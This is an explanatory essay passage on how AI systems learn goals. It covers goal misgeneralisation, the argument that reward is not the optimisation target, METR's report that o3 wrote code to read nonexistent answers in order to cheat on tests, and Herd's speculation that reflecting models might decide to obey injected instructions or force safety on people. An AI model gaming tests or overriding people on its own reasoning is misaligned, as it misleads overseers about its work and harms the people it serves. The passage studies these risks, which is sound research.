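This uncertainty remains even with an explicit reward, because a model trained on it can still end up pursuing something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past obstacles to the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

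This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for a goal that only happened to match the intended one during training. Unlike in CoastRunners, the reward here was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which one was meant.

Suppose the company trains a model on perfectly accurate scores from real classes, but all the classes are of ten-year-olds, who like lessons with a cartoon dragon. The model could learn to write lessons that suit the class, or it could learn to add a dragon. Nobody would notice the difference until someone asked for a lesson for a different kind of class, such as apprentice electricians learning fractions.

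Alex Turner argues in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that in common training methods, high rewards strengthen whatever computations led to them. This doesn't necessarily create a system that wants reward, or even one that represents it. A network that received high rewards for good lessons might have learned to care about pupils, to please evaluators, to imitate a certain style, or to follow a mixture of habits too complicated to describe briefly.

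METR's account of o3 is consistent with this. Its tests give the model no reward for a high score, so METR treats the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in earlier training. In one set of tasks, o3 often wrote code to read the answers to coding problems, although there were no answers to read. This could have been a habit that was rewarded in training, or o3 could have wanted a high score and falsely believed the answers were there. A researcher could test which explanation is right by credibly stating that only honest solutions will count. A model that wanted the score would then have less reason to cheat, while a habit might persist. Merely asking a model not to cheat doesn't test this, because cheating could still raise the score.

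Turner's point therefore applies to both methods. We don't know exactly what goal a model has inferred from words, or what it has learned from an explicit reward, even though we know what training reinforced. In both cases, we have to test the model in situations where the plausible goals lead to different behaviour.

### Goals that change when a model thinks about them

A goal that passes those checks might still change. The researcher Seth Herd argued in 2025 that language models may reinterpret their goals by reasoning about them, especially once they work on long tasks and remember their conclusions. A model on such a task has to keep checking what each step is for, so that it doesn't waste effort on a useless subgoal. Herd expects it to eventually examine the reason for the user's request in the same way, and then why it follows requests at all.

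The first part of this is working out what the teacher would want. The teacher wants a more engaging lesson so that the pupils pay attention, and wants them to pay attention so that they understand fractions. A model that reasons this far will drop the hidden sharks, because they fit the wording of the request but don't help the pupils understand fractions. Many of the mistakes described above happen when a model stops this reasoning too soon.

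Herd worries about what a model might conclude from these questions. A chat model is trained to be helpful, to be harmless, to complete tasks and to reason well, but nobody has written down exactly how these fit together. A model that tried to work it out might conclude that being helpful only means following whatever instructions appear in its input, whether or not they come from a person. Or it might conclude that avoiding harm matters most and justifies forcing people to be safe. By imagining situations far from its training, the model could expose goal misgeneralisation that its ordinary work would never have revealed.

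Herd doesn't claim this is certain. A model with good values may well reach good conclusions, and training to follow users' goals may discourage such questions for a long time. Most people who think hard about their values don't become evil, but Herd points out that people have brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward that a language model may lack. When Herd wrote, no experiment had directly tested what happens when models reason at length about their own goals. The closest work had tested whether GPT-4-era models moved sensibly between subgoals and the goals those served.

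Herd thinks current models are already capable enough for such experiments. In a modest one, researchers could ask a model to rewrite the fractions lesson immediately, and again after reasoning at length about why anyone would want an engaging lesson. Teachers could compare the results without knowing which was which. If the reasoning usually brought the lessons closer to what the teachers wanted, that would be mildly reassuring about ordinary requests. It would be weak evidence about a model that spends months on a task and remembers what it decided about its purpose.
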